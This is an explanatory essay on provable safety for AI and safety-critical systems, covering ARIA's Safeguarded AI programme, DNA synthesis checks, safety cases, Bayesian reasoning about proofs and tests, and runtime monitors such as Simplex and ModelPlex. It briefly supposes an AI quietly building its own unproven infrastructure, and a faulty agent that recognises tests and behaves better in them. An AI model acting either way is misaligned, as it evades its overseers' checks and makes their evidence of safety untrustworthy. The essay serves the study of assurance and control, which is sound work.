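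The proposal works best if the stated goal covers everything that could go wrong. One commenter pointed out that a proof can show a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that the program's normal, permitted messages won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the proof would have to include every other system the messages might reach. Omohundro also accepted that an AI that builds its own hidden infrastructure is a potentially huge problem, because nothing in that infrastructure would require a proof.

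Dantas and colleagues found that monitoring agents while they run is the most mature way of enforcing safe behaviour, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover one or a few steps ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deliberately imposing a similar limit by letting the AI act for a short period, then requiring a new proof or switching to a simple backup system. This makes each proof much easier, and new measurements keep the model from drifting from reality. But acceptable steps can still add up to an unacceptable result, unless the specification describes the result.

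### The DNA synthesis machine

Both sides discuss a machine that makes DNA to order and must not make anything dangerous, but they often have different claims in mind. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he demands a simulation of the human body when the proposal was only for machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. But Dickson was attacking something his opponents had proposed. The 2024 paper includes both the narrow version and a much wider one, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that its risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want designs that are "provably safe for humans".

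He is right about the wide claim. Whether an unfamiliar sequence is harmful depends on biology, and no model can predict this with the reliability of a proof. The machine would be easy to prove safe if it refused every sequence not already known to be harmless. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want it to accept sequences that are useful for medicine, many of which are new.

The narrow claim looks quite different. Suppose the specification is that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list, or anything within ten letters of one. The full claim that the machine keeps people safe then breaks up into parts that need different evidence:

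| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software rejects every order that is too close to the list | Proof |
| The circuits pass on only approved orders | Proof about the design, inspection of the machine |
| The chemistry makes the sequence that the software approved | Measured error rate |
| The list contains what is dangerous | Experiments and expert judgement |
| Nobody has tampered with the machine | Sensors and inspection |
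| Nobody uses a machine without these checks | Law and enforcement |

Proof is the right tool for the first line. There are about 10^602 possible 1,000-letter orders, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and a customer who wants to get past the check will look for orders the testers didn't try. The property also concerns only text, so the world model hardly matters.

The third line shows how a measurement can complete a proof. Suppose the chemistry puts in a wrong letter once in 1,000, and each of the three possible wrong letters is equally likely. An approved order differs from a listed sequence in more than ten places. The chance that random errors turn one into the other is then less than

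(0.001/3)^10 ≈ 2 × 10^-35.

No test could directly show a probability that low. The calculation needs only an ordinary measurement of the error rate and the assumption that errors are independent. A mechanical fault might cause many errors at once, so engineers would have to test that assumption too.

A disaster would probably come from one of the remaining lines. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest measures for some of them, such as sensors that erase the machine's cryptographic keys if anyone opens it, and global rules that require proofs. But nobody can prove that governments will adopt the rules. The narrow version is still worth building because it removes one way of making a known pathogen, but it does not guarantee protection against engineered pandemics.

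### What happened to ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing this proposal through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 and was directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. As of April 2025, nine teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

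Then AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, he says the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the work because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and he thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million for this part went into tools for writing and checking proofs.

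More importantly for the dispute, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page, attributes this to progress that falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can download a dangerous AI, showing that another AI works well behind a gatekeeper offers little protection. Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in her May 2026 programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

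The results so far are modest. One first-round team, working on drug supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the chains, and identified promising uses. It is still building and testing with industrial partners. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its success.

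Ammann hopes to return to physical systems, and ARIA doesn't say that it gave up on them because the world is too hard to model. She wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, which would be a large step beyond current tools. But for now the programme has moved from the claims that Dickson doubted to the ones he accepted. The new focus has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers.

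Other researchers have asked similarly narrow questions. The June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving is about the computers that AI runs on, not whether the AI itself behaves well. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that verification will secure large parts of vulnerable systems without removing every risk.

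### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Omohundro relayed predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and said this would make many more safety applications possible. The prediction about theorems was right, and AI has since written proofs about widely used libraries and a messaging app. Few organisations could have paid people to write these proofs. The cost of proof was once reason enough to reject most of these plans, but for software it no longer is. AI can also repair a proof after each update, whereas a human team might have let it go out of date.

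Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, but he didn't think this would help much with modeling the world. That still looks right for biology and society. An AI can write many models of how a virus affects people, but somebody still has to find out which is true. Experiments take time, and some of the most important would be unethical. AI can probably help more in engineering, where it can write a model, compare it with recorded data and correct it many times a day.

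Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't ensure that a specification matches what people meant, so ARIA is funding tools that help people find the odd cases and hidden assumptions in specifications. Ammann also lists as unsolved the problem of how a buyer can know that a proof is about the system in question and not another one. Dickson raised the same objection.

The AI itself remains the hardest thing to prove anything about. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed converting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which could then be covered by proofs that take little effort. Gross and colleagues based proofs on an understanding of how a network works, but only for tiny transformers. If AI could do the conversion for a large language model, that would defeat much of Dickson's argument about the software, but not his argument about viruses and voters.

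## Combining proofs and tests in one safety case

The DNA machine needs a proof for its software, a measured error rate for its chemistry and inspections for much of the rest. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence shows that the machine is safe enough to sell. Many industries require a safety case for such decisions. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend making every step of the safety case's argument deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are true. This may require more evidence, but it confines doubts to the individual claims, where a critic can look for them.

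### Stating a result so that others can use it

"We verified the robot" is no use in a safety case. For the robot in the corridor, a usable statement has four parts:

- **Property:** the robot never enters cell 501.
- **Thing analysed:** a model with 1,000 cells in which every step moves the robot two cells.
- **Assumptions:** the robot starts on an even cell, its wheel never slips, and it never passes through the cell in between.
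- **Evidence for each assumption:** an inspection of the starting position, three million test steps without a slip, and a recording of the motor.

The proof assumes that the wheel never slips, but the test shows only, with 95% confidence, that it slips less than once in a million steps, so the combined claim can no longer include the word "never". If the robot takes 1,000 steps a day, the evidence supports a rate of less than one slip in about three years. A test result needs the same four parts, including the exact software version and the reasons for thinking the tests resemble real use.

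In *What Use is Verified Software?*, Rushby (2007) suggests a common scale for the results of proofs and tests. A proof supports an unconditional claim, such as that a program has no run-time errors, but people may doubt the proof, so an assessor might be 99.9% sure of the claim. After testing, the same assessor might be 95% sure that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

Such numbers are hard to combine because evidence for a strong claim may not support a weaker claim that follows from it. Suppose somebody draws a card and reveals that it is an ace. The card is now more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but it is no more likely to be red than before. Rushby concludes that proofs of weak properties, such as the absence of crashes, are awkward to combine with tests of the whole system. He would combine all the proofs first and then add the tests.

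### Possibly perfect systems

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. They judge perfection against what safety requires, so a program proved correct against the wrong specification is imperfect. A proof can only raise the probability that a system is perfect, so they call the system "possibly perfect". For simple, thoroughly analysed software, they consider it credible to put the remaining chance that the system is imperfect between 1% and 0.01%.

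The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults, and it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems is a mistake, because the same difficult situations tend to defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by multiplying a failure rate by a probability of imperfection. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. They assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does, and get

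probability of failure ≤ pA × pB.

The multiplication works because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand that makes A more likely to fail can't also make B imperfect.

The result has conditions. Either channel must be able to make the system safe on its own, B must be simple enough for perfection to be believable, and the two must share very little. An assessor's doubts about them may also be connected. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels. With C = 10^-5, pA = 10^-3 and pB = 10^-2, the limit is

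10^-5 + 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 2 × 10^-5,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both channels to 10^-4 would reduce the product to 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5. Past that point, more proofs and tests of the separate channels are a waste of money, and the engineers should look for shared misunderstandings.

Another rule doesn't require the doubts to be independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% sure that pB is below 10^-4 can be 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 10^8 demands. Littlewood and Rushby quote the slogan "multiply the claims and add the doubts". But the rule sets no limit on how badly the system might do in the other 15% of cases.

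They admit that nobody has experience in estimating pB, and this is the weakest part of the method. The method is still better than ignoring the proof or treating it as certain.

### What clean tests add to a proof

Suppose engineers have proved a system safe but have a 5% doubt that their model is right. If the model is wrong, the system fails once in 100 uses. They run 300 independent, realistic tests, and the system passes them all. A faulty system would manage this with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, while a perfect one always would. By Bayes' rule, the remaining doubt is

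(0.05 × 0.99^300) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99^300) ≈ 0.0026,

or 0.26%, about a twentieth of what it was.

Now suppose that the hidden fault appears only once in a million uses. A faulty system would pass all 300 tests with probability 99.97%, so the doubt stays at about 5% after the system passes. Reducing it to 0.26% would take three million tests. A few hundred tests can therefore reduce doubt about common faults, but they barely change doubt about rare ones.

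Whether the remaining doubt matters depends on how often people use the system. There might be a 5% chance that the system has a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure on each use. The chance of any failure is then about one in 20,000 over 1,000 uses, which may be acceptable, but almost 5% over ten million uses.

Tests also can't reveal a mistake they share with the proof. If the engineers took both the proof's specification and the tests' pass criteria from the same faulty document, the system will keep passing despite the mistake. Rushby describes an analysis by Littlewood and Wright in which passing harder tests can even reduce confidence, because faulty pass criteria become the more likely explanation for the passes. Someone who hasn't worked on the proof should therefore decide what counts as a failure.

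### Avoiding a guess about the hidden fault

The example used two numbers that nobody had measured: the 5% doubt and the rate of one failure in 100 uses. Conservative Bayesian methods do not need the failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need only the probability that the system has no faults, and assume whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction.

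Suppose a proof's makers are 95% confident in it, and the system then passes 300 tests without a failure. The fault most likely to make the next use fail is one that appears about once in 300 uses, because the tests would probably have exposed a more common fault, and a rarer one would be less likely to appear on that use. Even in this worst case, the chance that the next use fails is about one in 16,000. With the proof alone, the chance could be as high as 5%, since a faulty system might fail every time. The tests alone would leave it at one in 301, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no earlier opinion. Combining the two makes the chance of failure about 50 times lower than testing alone does.

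The method helps even with a mediocre proof. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a safety system in cars that has an even chance of being free of faults. If the whole fleet runs for a year without a failure, then even in the worst case the chance of a second failure-free year is above 80%.

The assessor has to redo the calculation for each claim, because the worst case for one prediction isn't the worst for another. For example, a single clean test would prove a system perfect if the assessor assumed that a faulty system fails every time, even though that assumption sounds as pessimistic as possible. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, and to systems that have failed some of their tests. They also warn that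 small departures from independence between tests can change the answer a lot. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the doubt about independence in the calculation.

To estimate the 5%, an organisation can look at how its earlier proofs turned out, but it never learns for certain that an old product had no faults. Software assessors rarely find out whether they were right, and Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people become good at judging probabilities when they get this feedback quickly, as weather forecasters do.

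### Monitoring the system in use

Engineers can check the system while it runs if a fault is too rare for tests to find or if the world may change after the tests. The Simplex design pairs a component too complex to verify with a simple, verified one. Sha explains it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast, unverified program can rearrange the records, but verified software stops it from changing, adding or deleting any, and then checks the order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program does the sorting, so the output is always correct.

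A controller's commands are harder to check, since the right command may be unknown. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If not, the simple controller takes over. The states from which it can recover form the recoverable region. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, describes finding this region as a key step. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the limits of a second controller based on the older 747.

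Simplex works only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple component or the switch, the simple component gets to run in time, and it can handle every fault the engineers planned for. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, adds that physical damage can defeat the design, because a damaged machine may move differently and the recoverable region from before the damage may be wrong.

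ModelPlex deals with the assumption that the model is right. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a theorem prover to turn a verified model into checks that a computer can do in use. It is like comparing a model with recorded runs, except that the system can still react. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres and now contains 9.8, and the controller acts at least every half second. There are three checks:

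- **Controller monitor:** is the command one that the proof allows? The most that can safely flow in is (10 − 9.8)/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second, so a command for more doesn't reach the valve.
- **Model monitor:** did the water rise as the model predicted? An inflow of 0.4 for half a second should add 0.2 litres, give or take a small tolerance. If it adds 0.25, the model is wrong, but the tank has already overflowed.
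- **Prediction monitor:** would the command be safe even if the model were slightly wrong? If the real flow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the limit falls to 0.3.

ModelPlex needs sensors for every quantity in its checks, a limit on how far actual behavior can deviate from the model, checks that run often enough, and a fallback that has been proved safe. Without that limit, it can detect a deviation but can't guarantee that it will do so in time.

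A perfect monitor can still make things worse if it checks the wrong property. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor triggered a reset that blanked their instruments for a while. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the roll was real. Littlewood and Rushby, who describe the case, point out that the monitor worked exactly as specified. They recommend monitoring properties from the safety case itself and considering the harm a false alarm could do before installing a monitor.

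### The order of work

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, begin with what the system is. This is sensible, since a team that starts with its favourite tool will tend to prove whatever the tool can handle. A practical order is:

| Step | What to do | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Fix the system's boundary, the harm to prevent and the tolerable rate | People disagree about whether a particular run was a failure |
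| Model | Model the parts where timing and rare combinations matter, with surroundings that can do anything plausible | The real system does something that the model can't, or the dangerous situation never occurs in the model |
| Prove | Prove what must never happen, for the simplest component that can prevent it | The proof still succeeds after somebody breaks the program on purpose |
| Test | Test each assumption of the proof, then the whole system in realistic use | The system fails in a way that the proof had ruled out |
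| Monitor | Watch the assumptions that may change or that are too rare to test | Alarms are frequent, or nobody has ever tried the fallback |

Some of these signs should lead the team to redo earlier work. Frequent alarms mean that the model needs revising, and raising the alarm threshold would only hide this. If a possibly perfect component fails a single test in its final assessment, Littlewood and Rushby want the engineers to replace it entirely, because the claim of perfection is now false. A proof can also reveal inadequate testing. Rushby notes that automatic code analysis has found bugs in aircraft software that had passed the strictest level of other checks.

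The proof should usually be about the component that prevents the harm, not the AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticize the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", because they think safe use should be the priority.

### A car and an agent

Consider a car with a learned driving system and a simple verified brake controller as a backup. The property is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier examples, the car needs 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so the brake controller has to take over before the gap falls below 15 metres. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, which increases the stopping distance to 21.7 metres. The engineers should find this out before an emergency stop by testing the brakes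 on wet roads, and use the worst result in the proof. They should also compare every ordinary stop with the model to catch wear.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended this kind of argument to the program that runs on a robot, so that safety depended on whether the physical surroundings matched the model. For a car, the hard part of meeting that condition is detecting obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, report the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of learned perception. If the cameras miss one obstacle in 10,000 and both controllers depend on them, the car will fail to brake for that obstacle however good the proof is. A separate radar would help, but the engineers have to measure how often the radar and cameras miss the same obstacle, because heavy rain may affect both. The car's safety case therefore combines a proof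 about braking with a measured miss rate for perception.

The same steps establish less for the customer-service agent that pays refunds. Besides requiring an identity check, the payment software can provably limit refunds to £100 each and £2,000 a day. If every payment goes through it, the company can't lose more than £2,000 a day to refunds, but the agent could still pay improper refunds within those limits. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) likewise treats action control as a strong limit on what an agent can reach, but not as protection against abuse within that limit.

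The method does not work for refunds within the limit. The payment software cannot distinguish a £90 refund to a fraudster from one to an honest customer, so there is no recoverable region to calculate. No equation predicts what the next customer will write, so ModelPlex has no prediction to compare with what happens. The agent can hand doubtful cases to a person, but companies use agents largely to avoid that. The agent's written reasoning can help to find accidental mistakes, but it is not evidence of safety if an attacker controls the agent.

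Clean tests can also be much weaker evidence if the language model can recognise a test. Suppose a faulty agent fails once in 100 real uses but, as in the earlier example, only once in 10,000 tests. Then 300 clean tests reduce a 5% probability that the agent is faulty only to 4.9%, whereas they would reduce it to 0.26% if a faulty agent failed as often in tests as in real use. Until somebody finds better evidence, the company should set the daily limit at an amount it can afford to lose every day.
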